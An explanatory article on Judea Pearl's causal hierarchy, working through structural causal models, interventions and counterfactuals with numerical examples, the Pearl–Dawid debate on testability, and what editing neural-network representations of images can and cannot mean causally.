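# Interventions, counterfactuals and learned representations in Pearl's causal framework

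## What are the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy?

Computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy divides questions about cause and effect into three levels: what one observes, what would follow from an action, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Questions at the third level are called counterfactuals. Neural network researchers have adopted the word, often using it for an image or text that a network produces after someone edits its internal values.

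A researcher can make a photographed face look older by using one network to turn the photograph into a list of numbers, shifting that list along a direction that goes with age, and using another network to turn the shifted list back into a picture. The researcher calls the result what the person would have looked like at a greater age, but it could also be just a picture of somebody older with a similar face. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, shifted faces in this way along a direction for the label "Young" and described the method as counterfactual. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, whose edits include changing the age of celebrity faces, insist that the result depict the same individual and not a new image with the requested attributes.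 Whether an edited picture meets that requirement depends on what "would have looked like" means, which Pearl's framework defines exactly.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The framework rests on an object called a structural causal model, or SCM. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a 4-tuple ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

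- U is a set of exogenous variables, background factors whose values come from outside the model.
- V is a set of endogenous variables, the ones whose values the model accounts for.
- F is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable. The function for V_i has the form v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i), where pa_i stands for the values of the other endogenous variables that feed directly into V_i (its "parents") and u_i for the values of the exogenous variables that do.
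- P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

Each equation is an assignment in which the right-hand side produces the value of the left-hand side. We consider only models without feedback loops, so once every exogenous variable has a value, solving the equations in order gives a single value for every other variable. A full setting u of the exogenous variables is a unit, meaning one individual case, such as a patient or a photograph. The equations are deterministic, and all the randomness in an SCM comes from P(U), which describes how common each kind of unit is.

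Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice. The exogenous variables U1 and U2 are the numbers on the dice, and an onlooker learns only their sum, X = U1 + U2, and their difference, Y = U1 − U2. There are 36 equally likely units. If the onlooker sees a sum of 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0.

Now suppose that somebody announces the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. This is an intervention, for which Pearl writes do(X=2). It deletes the equation for X, puts the constant 2 in its place, and leaves the other equations and P(U) as they were. The altered model is a submodel, M_x. In the submodel the difference is still U1 − U2, so it equals 0 with probability 1/6, exactly as it did before anyone announced anything:

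P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1, but P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) = 1/6.

X, the sum of the dice, is 2 whether we condition on X = 2 or intervene to set X to 2. When we condition, the sum is evidence about the dice because it arose from them, whereas a sum imposed by intervention is no evidence about them.

The potential response Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes for unit u when X is set to x. We find it by solving the submodel M_x for Y with the exogenous variables held at u. If the dice show 5 and 3, then Y_{X=2}(5, 3) = 2, because the false announcement has no effect on the difference. A potential response is a definite value with no probability attached, because the unit is fixed.

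Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, interprets "had X been x" as an instruction to make the smallest change to the model that guarantees X = x, which is to replace the equation for X. When the dice show 5 and 3, the original equation gives X = 8, which appears to contradict X = 2, but the submodel no longer contains that equation, so there is no contradiction. The instruction doesn't require an explanation of how X came to have the new value.

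### How one model assigns probabilities at each level

An SCM yields probabilities at all three levels by adding up P(u) over the units that satisfy some condition, and only the condition differs between levels.

The first level is **observing**. P(Y=y) is the total probability of the units for which the unmodified equations give Y = y. A conditional probability such as P(Y=y | X=x) is a ratio of two such totals. For example, a doctor might ask how likely a disease is given a symptom.

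At the level of **intervention**, P(Y=y | do(X=x)) is the total probability of the units u for which Y_x(u) = y. The population is the same as before, but the equations are those of the submodel. An example of a question at this level is *If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?*

At the third level, **imagining**, the condition may refer to several submodels at once. For example, P(Y_x=y, Y_w=z) is the total probability of the units that would show y if X were x and would also show z if X were w. One of the models may be the unmodified one, as in P(Y_x=y | X=x′, Y=y′), which is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. *Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?* is a question of this kind, because it concerns whether the headache would have continued without the aspirin, given that the person took it and the headache stopped.

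*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note that sets out the levels in a table, explains why they form a hierarchy. A shop's sales records show how much customers bought at the prices they faced, but not how much they would buy if the shop doubled its price, because customers would react to the new price. A controlled experiment can show that. But no experiment can show how people who have already taken a drug would have fared without it. A model that can answer such counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations.

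Pearl uses the word "counterfactual" in both a wide and a narrow sense. Pearl (2013) calls Y_x(u) "the counterfactual", and so counts P(Y_x=y) as a *prospective* counterfactual, which a randomised trial can in principle measure. *Retrospective* counterfactuals, by contrast, have variables that belong to different hypothetical worlds, and they may or may not be testable. In the narrow sense, a counterfactual is a retrospective query, which combines what happened to a unit with what would have happened to the same unit under an intervention. The question about the aged face is a counterfactual in this sense because it starts from a photograph of a particular person and asks about that person at a different age.

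### A drug that looks helpful and is harmful on average

The three levels can give three very different numbers for what sounds like one question. In the main worked example of Bareinboim and colleagues, X is a drug, Y is survival and Z is hypertension, each equal to 1 or 0. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to the disease (U_r = 1), which does not appear in the hospital's records. Three further exogenous variables, U_z, U_x and U_y, equal 1 with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, independently of one another and of resistance. The equations amount to this:

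- Hypertension (Z) occurs in resistant patients with U_z = 1, and in nobody else.
- Physicians give the drug (X = 1) to patients with hypertension when U_x = 1, and to patients without it when U_x = 0. So 90% of patients with hypertension get the drug and 10% of the others do.
- On the drug, resistant patients survive and the rest die. Off the drug, a resistant patient survives if U_y = 1 and a non-resistant patient survives if U_y = 0.

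The drug therefore raises the survival of resistant patients from 70% to 100%, and lowers that of everybody else from 30% to zero.

Four yes-or-no background factors make sixteen types of patient, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) list them all, with their probabilities, in the technical-report version of the chapter. Merging the types that agree on resistance, on prescription and on both potential responses leaves eight:

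| Resistant | Physicians give the drug | Survives with drug | Survives without drug | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.1505 |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 0.0645 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.0245 |
| yes | no | yes | no | 0.0105 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 0.0225 |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.0525 |
| no | no | no | yes | 0.2025 |
| no | no | no | no | 0.4725 |

The two survival columns are the potential responses Y_{X=1}(u) and Y_{X=0}(u). Real hospitals never have such a table, because they can observe only one of the two responses for each patient. Given the table, we can answer every question by selecting rows and adding their shares.

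In the hospital's records, physicians give the drug to 0.29 of the population, and the treated patients who survive make up 0.1505 + 0.0645 = 0.215. The survival rate among the treated is therefore 0.215/0.29 = 0.741. The untreated make up 0.71 of the population and their survivors 0.0245 + 0.2025 = 0.227, so their survival rate is 0.227/0.71 = 0.320. The survival rate is 42 percentage points higher among patients on the drug.

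If a health official orders the drug for everyone, the equation for X becomes X = 1 and the prescription column no longer matters. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is then the sum of every row with a "yes" under "survives with drug", which is 0.25. If nobody gets the drug, the corresponding sum is 0.1505 + 0.0245 + 0.0225 + 0.2025 = 0.40, so the drug now *lowers* survival by 15 points.

The sign flips because the physicians' rule sorts patients by resistance, which the physicians cannot see. They prescribe mainly for hypertension, and in this population only resistant patients have hypertension. As a result, 74% of the treated are resistant, compared with 5% of the untreated and 25% of the whole population. According to the table, 59.7% of the treated would have survived without the drug, whereas only 32.0% of the untreated actually survive. So about 28 of the 42 points reflect who received the drug, and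 the remaining 14 are the drug's benefit to those patients. The official's order extends the drug to the other 71% of the population, nearly all of them non-resistant, and cuts their survival from 32.0% to 4.9%, a loss that far outweighs the benefit to the treated.

A reversal can occur even when the treatment helps nobody. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic with two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1, and a single exogenous variable U, which represents age and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients with U of at least 0.8 and treatment 1 to the rest. A patient recovers if U < 0.4 − ηX, where η is a number between 0 and 0.4. With η = 0.1, the recorded recovery rate is 37.5% on treatment 1 and zero on treatment 0, because treatment 0 goes only to patients too old to recover on either. Under intervention, the rates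 are 30% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 0, and every patient who recovers on treatment 1 would also have recovered on treatment 0.

Back at the hospital, consider the patients who did not get the drug and died. Would the drug have saved them? In symbols the question is P(Y_{X=1}=1 | X=0, Y=0), and it belongs to the imagining level, because the condition on the right describes what happened and the event on the left concerns a world with a different prescription. Two rows of the table fit what happened, with shares of 0.0105 and 0.4725, which add up to 0.483. (Pearl's name for this step, inferring a unit's background factors from what one has observed of it, is abduction.) Only the patients in the smaller row would have lived with the drug:

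0.0105 / 0.483 = 0.0217.

About 2% of them would have survived. The estimate from the experiment alone would be 25%, the survival rate when everybody takes the drug, which is more than ten times too high for these patients. The 25% is correct for a patient we know nothing about, but a patient who died without the drug is very probably not resistant, and the drug is fatal for non-resistant patients.

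The same method applies to the untreated patients who survived. Of these, 0.0245/0.227 = 0.1079 would also have survived with the drug, so roughly nine in ten would have died with it. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the physicians were choosing their patients well, and the table supports this. Overall survival under the physicians' practice is 0.215 + 0.227 = 0.442, which is higher than it would be if everyone or no one received the drug.

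All these calculations relied on knowing the full model. A trial of the drug would give the total for each survival column, but not which "yes" in one column goes with which "no" in the other. The causal hierarchy theorem, proved in the same chapter, shows that such gaps between the levels are almost unavoidable.

### Encoders, decoders and activations

The aged face also involves terms from machine learning. A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the input as a(0) = x, the result of layer l as a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)), and the output as the result of the last layer. The lists in between are called hidden activations because they are neither the input nor the output, but anyone who runs the network on their own computer can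 read them, or overwrite one and let the remaining layers compute from the altered value.

A representation is a vector (a list of numbers) that a network computes from its input, so a hidden activation is a representation. Joshi and colleagues use the word only for activations re-expressed in new coordinates that may make some structure easier to see.

An encoder is a network, or the part of one, that takes an input such as an image and returns a representation. A decoder goes the other way, from a vector to an image. When a decoder can turn a vector back into an input, the vector is called a latent code. The two halves need not come from the same training run. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, take an existing image network as the encoder, leave it unchanged, and train a decoder to draw pictures from its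 representations. Their edit is a single addition,

z′ = z + δv,

where z is the representation of the original image, v is a direction of length 1 and δ is the distance to move. With z = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and δ = 2, the edited vector is (2.0, 0.2, 2.1). Real representations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the operation is no more complicated than this. The decoder then draws z′, and Bender and colleagues call the resulting picture a counterfactual.

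Denton and colleagues built their system in the opposite order. They first trained a generator, which does the decoder's job, to turn random codes into realistic faces, then trained an encoder to recover the code behind a generated face. To find the "Young" direction, they encoded celebrity photographs, fitted a linear classifier to separate the codes of faces with the label from those without it, and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They wanted to know, among other things, whether a smile detector's output would change "if this person's hair had been longer". But they ran the tests on faces generated from random codes, so the question did not refer to a real person.

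An ordinary photograph shows a real person, so there are two SCMs to consider. The data-generating model describes the world that produced the picture, where a person's age affects their hair and skin, and these affect the photograph. The network model describes the network's own computation, where the photograph determines the code. "Had this person been older" refers to a new value of age in the data-generating model, whereas adding δv to the code changes a number in the network model.

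## What does a counterfactual require that an intervention does not?

A counterfactual requires information about the exogenous variables of one particular unit, whereas an intervention requires only their distribution in the population. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. The interventional effect of guessing heads rather than tails is zero, because either guess wins half the time. But since you guessed heads and lost, the coin landed tails, so guessing tails would have won.

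### Abduction, action and prediction

The calculation for the hospital's untreated patients followed Pearl's three-step procedure for computing a counterfactual from an SCM. The procedure uses evidence e about a unit to find the probability that Y would have been y had X been x.

1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the distribution of the exogenous variables from P(u) to P(u | e). In a model with deterministic equations, this means discarding every u that would not have produced e and rescaling the rest so that they add up to 1.
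2. Action: set X to x, which gives the submodel M_x.
3. Prediction: solve the submodel for each remaining u, and add up P(u | e) over those that give Y = y.

An interventional query uses only the second and third steps, with the original P(u) in place of P(u | e). To simulate it, we draw new noise from the whole population for every run. For a counterfactual, we reuse the observed unit's noise or, if the evidence does not determine that noise, draw only from the values that could have produced the evidence.

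We can apply the steps to a medical example from De Lara (2025), *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*. Patients receive a dose T between 0 and 10, and their health is Y = m(T) + U, where m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14) and U is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and her health is 5. We want to know what her health would have been at a dose of 6. Since m(4) = 7.82, abduction gives U = 5 − 7.82 = −2.82. Action sets T to 6. Since m(6) = 9.75, prediction gives 9.75 − 2.82 = 6.93. If we instead gave a dose of 6 to a patient picked at random, their health would follow a normal distribution with mean 9.75 and standard deviation 1. Alice's result is far below that mean because we kept her own noise value of −2.82.

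A question belongs to the third level, counterfactuals, when it includes evidence about something that the intervention overrides or might have changed, such as the treatment the unit actually took or its later outcome. Other facts about the unit don't make the question counterfactual. For example, a trial confined to sixty-year-olds can measure a drug's effect at sixty, because the drug doesn't change anybody's age.

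### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Let X and U be independent fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when the two coins differ and 0 when they match. The potential responses depend only on U:

| U | Y_{X=0} in A | Y_{X=1} in A | Y_{X=0} in B | Y_{X=1} in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time when no one intervenes. Setting either variable to 0 or 1 leaves the other equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two models therefore agree on every observational and interventional distribution, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

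For a unit with X = 0 and Y = 0, abduction gives U = 0 in both models. The probability that Y would have been 1 if X had been 1 is therefore 0 in model A and 1 in model B.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent pair of models, adapted from Pearl, in which X is a treatment and Y is recovery. In one model, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway, while in the other, that patient would have lived without it. A perfect trial would show that the treatment has no effect on survival, but it couldn't show whether the treatment killed this patient.

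Answers between 0 and 1 are just as compatible with the data. Suppose another background variable W equals 1 with probability q, and a unit follows model B's equation when W = 1 and model A's when W = 0. Every observational and interventional distribution stays the same, but the counterfactual probability is now q.

Pearl's *Comment*, a 2000 reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, explains where this freedom comes from. When X and Y are both binary, a unit can respond in only four ways, however complicated its background factors are: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. In model A, half the units are "always 0" and half are "always 1", while in model B, half are "equal" and half are "opposite". A trial measures two numbers, P(Y_{X=1}=1), which is the combined share of "always 1" and "equal", and P(Y_{X=0}=1), which is the combined share of "always 1" and "opposite".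 The four shares must also add up to 1, which gives three equations for four unknowns.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that the problem with the coin models is typical. The theorem covers SCMs without feedback loops that have finitely many endogenous variables, each taking finitely many values. Two models *agree* at a level if all of that level's probabilities are the same in both. A higher level *collapses* to a lower one, relative to a model M*, if every model with the same endogenous variables that agrees with M* at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. If the third level collapsed to the second, a complete set of experiments on M* would settle every counterfactual about it. According to the theorem, the set of models relative to which any level collapses to a lower one has Lebesgue measure zero.

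Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. To apply it to models, Bareinboim and colleagues group all the models that agree on every third-level probability, and represent each group by a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. The groups for which some level collapses take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. The levels stay distinct "almost always" in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of belonging to one of these groups.

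Interventional distributions sometimes do determine the counterfactuals. Let X be a fair coin and let Y = X. Setting X to 1 always gives Y = 1, and setting it to 0 always gives Y = 0. Every unit must then be of the "equal" type, so the experiments determine the counterfactuals. Observational distributions, however, never determine all the interventional ones, because for every SCM, some other SCM has the same observational distribution but different interventional distributions.

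The proof that the third level separates from the second relies on a small change to the model. Given two settings of the exogenous variables that yield different values of some potential response, the altered model swaps those values with a small probability. The swap preserves the overall frequency of each value and, if done carefully, every interventional distribution, but it changes which responses occur together in the same unit. This requires some randomness in how the model's variables respond, which the model with Y = X lacks.

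The theorem implies that when we know nothing else about the model, experiments leave at least one third-level quantity undetermined, though they may still determine others. The exceptions have measure zero but could still be common in practice, because real systems do not come from a random draw. A deterministic machine may well be one of these exceptions.

### Monotonicity, bounds and functional form

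With further assumptions, data can narrow the range of a counterfactual's probability or even determine it exactly. Suppose 60% of the people who take aspirin in a randomised trial lose their headache within half an hour, compared with 40% of those who don't. One participant took aspirin and their headache went away. What is the probability that it would have stayed without the aspirin?

We write b for the share of people who would recover with aspirin but not without it. With aspirin, 60% of people recover. At most 40% would also recover without it, so b is at least 0.2. It cannot be more than 0.6, because everyone in this group recovers with aspirin. To restrict attention to people who took aspirin and recovered, we divide by 0.6. The probability that one of them would not have recovered without aspirin is therefore between 1/3 and 1, and the trial cannot narrow this range.

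Monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment never has the opposite of its usual effect. Here, it means that aspirin never prolongs a headache that would otherwise have stopped. This assumption removes one of the four response types, so the three equations have a single solution. In the aspirin trial, b is then exactly 0.2 and the probability is exactly 1/3. Pearl's general formula for this probability is the average effect divided by the recovery rate among the treated.

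*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists monotonicity among its candidate experiments, as a measurement that no trial can make. The researcher supplies the result, zero, on other grounds, and those grounds need to be good. The drug in the previous section would badly violate the assumption, since 22.5% of the population would die with it but survive without it. Pearl points out that comparing experimental with non-experimental data can sometimes refute monotonicity, but not reliably, because model B violates monotonicity and produces exactly the same data as model A, which satisfies it.

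A known functional form can help even more. In Alice's case, additive noise made it possible to calculate U from one observation and get an exact answer. De Lara shows how much that answer depends on the form of the equation. In a second model, health is m(T) + U for doses below 5 and m(T) − U for doses above 5. Normal noise is symmetric about zero, so the distribution of health at each dose is the same as in the first model, and so is the result of any trial. But under the second model, Alice's health at a dose of 6 would have been 9.75 + 2.82 = 12.57.

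De Lara's third model gives each patient a separate noise value at every dose, and values at nearby doses are correlated. The correlation between doses 4 and 6 is about 0.61, so Alice's health at a dose of 6 is uncertain, with mean 8.04 and standard deviation 0.80. The first model preserves ranks, so a patient who does worse than 99% of people at one dose does so at every dose. The second reverses ranks between doses 4 and 6, and the third tends to preserve them.

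A textbook chapter from Manning warns that counterfactuals can be inaccurate when a researcher's SCM differs from the true one. Alice's case is more troublesome than that warning suggests, because all three models would pass every test against trial data. Researchers often choose additive noise because it is easy to fit, but that choice also determines the model's answer about what would have happened to Alice.

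### When the noise is fully known

If we know that a unit's exogenous variables have the value u, abduction is unnecessary because P(u | e) already assigns probability 1 to that value. The answer to "what would Y have been had X been x?" is then the potential response Y_x(u), which we can find exactly by intervening to set X to x while holding the exogenous variables at u.

This can happen because the evidence determines the noise, as it does in the bet and in Alice's additive model, or because somebody recorded the noise directly. Either way, all of the noise must be known. In the mixture of models A and B, someone who knows that U = 0 but doesn't know W can still say only that the probability is q.

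Even when we know u, we also need either the equations or the ability to run the mechanism again on the same u. In the coin example, we know that U = 0 in both models, but their answers are still opposite. A computer simulation can be rerun this way if its user has saved the inputs and the random seed (the number that determines all its random choices), but a patient can't go through the same illness twice under identical conditions.

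The causal hierarchy theorem limits what we can learn from data about an unknown model, so it is no obstacle here, where the model is known. Bareinboim and colleagues note that when scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian mechanics, they can compute the answer to any causal question.

### Two uses of the word

Pearl's broad use of "counterfactual" for any potential response is common. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) calls the Y_x(u) "counterfactual variables" and, in the next sentence, calls their distribution "interventional". The coin example shows how both descriptions can be right. Y_{X=1} is a fair coin in both models, as an experiment would confirm, and the models differ only in how its value is paired with that of Y_{X=0}.

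In Shpitser and Pearl's notation, an expression belongs to the second level if all its variables carry the same subscript, however many variables there are. When the subscripts differ, or only some of the variables have one, the expression in general belongs to the third level.

Wang and colleagues prefer the term "potential outcomes" for the whole set of responses because every response is potential before anyone assigns a treatment. Afterwards, the response to the treatment received is factual and the other is counterfactual. They add that many papers use "potential outcome" and "counterfactual" interchangeably. A paper that reports a "counterfactual outcome" may therefore have estimated only the effect of an intervention on a population. Readers can check whether the calculation uses information about what happened to the unit, as a counterfactual in the strict sense must. We use "counterfactual"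 in that strict sense from here on.

### Can anyone test a counterfactual?

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objected to the use of counterfactuals. Dawid argued that by definition nobody can observe what would have happened under a different treatment, so researchers cannot check their assumptions about it, but their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid also proposed a rule called Jeffreys's law, under which models that observation cannot distinguish should lead to the same inferences. Models A and B violate this rule because observation cannot distinguish them, but they lead to different inferences.

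Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, states the objection in symbols, using the example of someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. Let Y be the logarithm of the time until the headache goes. The decision requires only two distributions for Y, one for each choice. A structural model sets Y = μ_x + E_x, where μ_x is the average of Y under choice x, and also assumes that both errors, E_0 and E_1, already have definite values whichever choice the person makes. No data can reveal the correlation ρ between the errors, because nobody sees both for the same headache.

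Aspirin's effect on an individual depends heavily on ρ. Suppose that aspirin lowers the average of Y by 1 and that each error has a standard deviation of 1. If ρ = 1, aspirin shortens every headache by the same factor. If ρ = 0, the individual effect has a standard deviation of √2, and aspirin prolongs about 24% of headaches. Trial results would look the same in both cases, so the best decision based on them alone would also be the same.

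Dawid makes this argument about questions concerning the effects of causes, such as whether to take the aspirin. For questions about the causes of effects, such as whether the aspirin cured a headache that has already gone, he accepts that some form of counterfactual reasoning looks unavoidable. But he thinks people underestimate how hard it is to model such a problem properly.

In his 2000 reply to Dawid, Pearl compared counterfactuals with scientific laws. Ohm's law fixes the ratio of voltage to current in a resistor, even at currents nobody has passed through it, and physicists test it without sending two different currents through the resistor at the same moment. Pearl also argued that untestable assumptions do no harm if a conclusion has no practical consequences, and that any consequences it does have provide a test. The second claim seems too strong, because a court's finding that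 a drug killed a patient has serious consequences, yet later events may never show whether the finding was right.

To test the aspirin question, Pearl proposed following the same people through many headaches to see whether those who recovered after taking aspirin once are more likely than average to benefit from it again. This works if whatever makes a person respond to aspirin lasts from one headache to the next, an assumption that Pearl states and considers testable in principle. The coin models show why this assumption matters. If a unit keeps the same U, we can observe it at X = 0, switch X to 1, and see which model is correct. If U is a new coin toss each time, the second observation is a fair coin toss in both models, so it can't help us tell them apart. Pearl's test is therefore useful for stable traits, such as genetic resistance, but not for circumstances that never recur.

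Pearl and Dawid were still arguing more than twenty years later. In *Causation and decision* (2022), Pearl described Dawid's framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs. Dawid replied in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022) that Pearl had misunderstood the framework.

### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

Dawid believed that experiments can reach only the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, interventions, and so did Pearl's own collaborators. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) starts from that belief and works out which counterfactual probabilities researchers can still calculate from experimental results.

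In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) asked instead which third-level distributions an experimenter can sample directly. They call such distributions realizable. Their main physical assumption is that a unit can go through any given mechanism only once. A patient who has reacted to a drug can't go back and react to a placebo, and even after an antidote the patient's body may have changed.

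Under this assumption, it is still possible to sample from some third-level distributions. In one of their examples, a woman is trying to limit her time on a social media platform, which she can use on her phone or on a computer. Each evening she notes which device she feels like using, then uses one assigned at random. Her note records X, her natural choice, and she then observes Y_x, the outcome under the assigned choice. Together they are a sample from P(Y_x, X), which is a third-level distribution because X comes from the unmodified model and Y_x from a submodel.

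Such data can also improve decisions. The woman keeps to her limit on 65% of days when she follows her inclinations, and would do so on 70% if she always used the same device, whichever one it was. A rule that takes her inclination into account raises this to 75%. She reaches 80% if she also logs in on a randomly chosen device first, to see which advertisements appear, before choosing a device for the evening. These figures come from a model that Raghavan and Bareinboim built to demonstrate the advantage, so they prove that it is possible but don't show how common it is.

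A second technique changes the input to one part of a system but not the inputs to the others. Suppose a college uses one program to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships, and only an applicant's name reveals their race. The college can send the same CV to the two programs under different names. It then sees the admission decision under one perceived race and the scholarship decision under another for a single applicant.

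Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 pairs of such programs trained to satisfy second-level fairness measures, and nearly half still showed a disparity above 5% on the third-level measure that the college cared about. When they trained the programs on the third-level measure, nearly all met the requirement.

Their general result is a rule for an experimenter with the greatest possible powers of this kind. The rule uses a list of the variables in the query and all the variables that feed into them, each under the setting that applies to it. The distribution is realizable if and only if no variable appears in the list under two different settings. P(Y_x, X) is therefore realizable. When X affects Y, P(Y_x, Y_{x′}) is never realizable, because it includes the same outcome under two treatments, and neither is P(Y_x, X, Y), because it includes Y both with and without the intervention. The question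 about the coins has this last form, so even the new experiments cannot distinguish model A from model B.

Dawid's claim that nobody can observe such quantities was therefore too broad for the third level as a whole, but it holds for the most obvious questions, such as whether this patient would have lived or whether the aspirin cured this headache. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim define two families of distributions between the second level and the full third level that researchers can still observe through experiments. They find that models at higher levels can express more questions but rely on assumptions that are harder to test.

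A distribution that cannot be sampled directly can sometimes be calculated from others that can. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) give an algorithm that decides whether this is possible for a given causal graph, and prove that it misses no cases. For queries that cannot be calculated this way, they derive bounds, and in simulations the new kinds of counterfactual data tightened these bounds.

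The researcher has to choose within the bounds. De Lara agrees with Dawid that no experiment can check this choice, but defends making it because ideas such as harm and fairness to an individual depend on what would have happened to that person. De Lara proposes specifying how a unit's responses to different treatments are related separately from the distributions that a trial can measure, so that anyone can replace the untestable part and see how the answer changes.

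## What does it mean to set a representation that is computed from the input?

Any claim about what would have happened "had X been x" depends on which equation we replace. When X is a representation, it is unclear which one to replace, because a network computes X from an input that has causes of its own. Editing the network's representation of a photographed face could stand for a change in the network, in the photograph or in the person.

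An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that a photograph records only two numbers, the greyness of a person's hair (G) and the depth of their wrinkles (W). In the data-generating model, age causes both:

G = A + U_G and W = A + U_W,

where A is age in decades and the noise terms cover everything else that affects hair and skin. In the network model, the photograph X = (G, W) is the input. The network computes h = f(X) = G + W and outputs an estimated age of 5h years. Causation runs from age to the photograph, then to h, then to the estimate, and never backwards. One person is forty and went grey early, with U_G = 1 and U_W = 0. Their photograph is (5, 4), so h is 9 and the network's estimate is 45.

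"Set h to 13", the value that gives an estimate of 65, could mean any of these:

- Overwrite h. While the network runs, we replace the equation h = G + W by h = 13. The estimate becomes 65, but the photograph is still (5, 4) and the person is still forty. Activation patching does this with a value taken from another run.
- Select another input. We look for a photograph from which the network computes h = 13 unaided. Many would do, such as (8, 5) and (6, 7), so the instruction is incomplete until we add a rule for choosing among them.
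- Change the latent factor that h supposedly encodes. We set the person's age to 65 in the data-generating model and keep their noise values. The photograph becomes (7.5, 6.5), which makes h equal to 14 and the estimate 70, because this person looks five years older than they are at any age.

Overwriting h and selecting another photograph give the same estimate here because the photograph affects the estimate only through h. If the estimate also depended directly on G, overwriting h would leave the greyness at 5, while a new photograph would have its own greyness.

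### Why a feature of an image is not a separate cause

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) argue that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. One thing can cause another only if we can change them at least somewhat independently, and we can't add a smile to a photograph without changing some of its pixels.

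Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about any representation f(X) and do not include it as a separate variable in their SCM. They argue that f(X) cannot be an effect of X, because a change in f(X) would imply a change in X, and that it cannot be a cause of X, because a change in X can imply a change in f(X). They add that random disturbances must enter the relationships between an SCM's variables, whereas f(X) is an exact function of X. This requirement is stricter than the definition of Bareinboim and colleagues, which allows equations without noise, so the first argument, that X and f(X) cannot change independently, seems the better ground for the conclusion.

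It also explains why h can be a separate variable in the network model, where we can overwrite it without changing the input. The formula h = f(X) is the same in both cases, but only the running network contains a mechanism we can replace.

To distinguish changes to an image from changes to the world, Chalupka and colleagues write man(I=i) for an operation that replaces the pixels of an image I without changing the image's hidden causes. They compare this to moving the needle of a barometer, which doesn't affect the weather but may well cause somebody to pack an umbrella. Similarly, retouching a photograph of a person can change how viewers and networks interpret it, but not the person's age.

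### Drawing an input that has the required value

Where f(X) has no mechanism of its own, we can set it only by setting X. Wang and Jordan do this with a *functional intervention*, a definition that they take from Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*. Let C stand for all the causes of X, such as the design of a picture, and let Y be something that happens after X, such as an annotator's label. With sums in place of Wang and Jordan's integrals, the definition is

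P(Y | do(f(X)=z)) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_x P(x | c, f(X)=z) P(Y | do(X=x), c).

To simulate this intervention, we first draw a value c from the population. We then draw an input from those that occur with that c and have f(x) = z, in proportion to how often each occurs with c. We set X to that input and record Y. This is a *soft* intervention on X, meaning that it assigns X a new probability distribution instead of a constant value.

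Wang and Jordan's running example is a set of pictures in which grass and dogs tend to appear together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the pictures come from parks and half from indoors. Grass appears in 80% of the park pictures and 20% of the indoor ones (perhaps through a window), and dogs appear in 60% and 10%, respectively. Within each setting, grass and dogs occur independently, and the annotator writes "dog" exactly when there is a dog.

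Among pictures with grass, 50% get the label "dog", compared with 20% of those without. Under the functional intervention the figures are

P(dog | do(grass)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

and, by the same sum, 0.35 for do(no grass). Grass has no effect on the label. The difference arises because 80% of the pictures with grass come from parks, whereas the intervention keeps parks at half of the total.

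This result depends on the independence within each setting. If grassy park pictures contained more dogs than other park pictures, selecting pictures with grass would also tend to select pictures with dogs, and grass would appear to influence an annotator who ignores it. Wang and Jordan exclude this possibility by assuming that C accounts for all the dependence between pixels.

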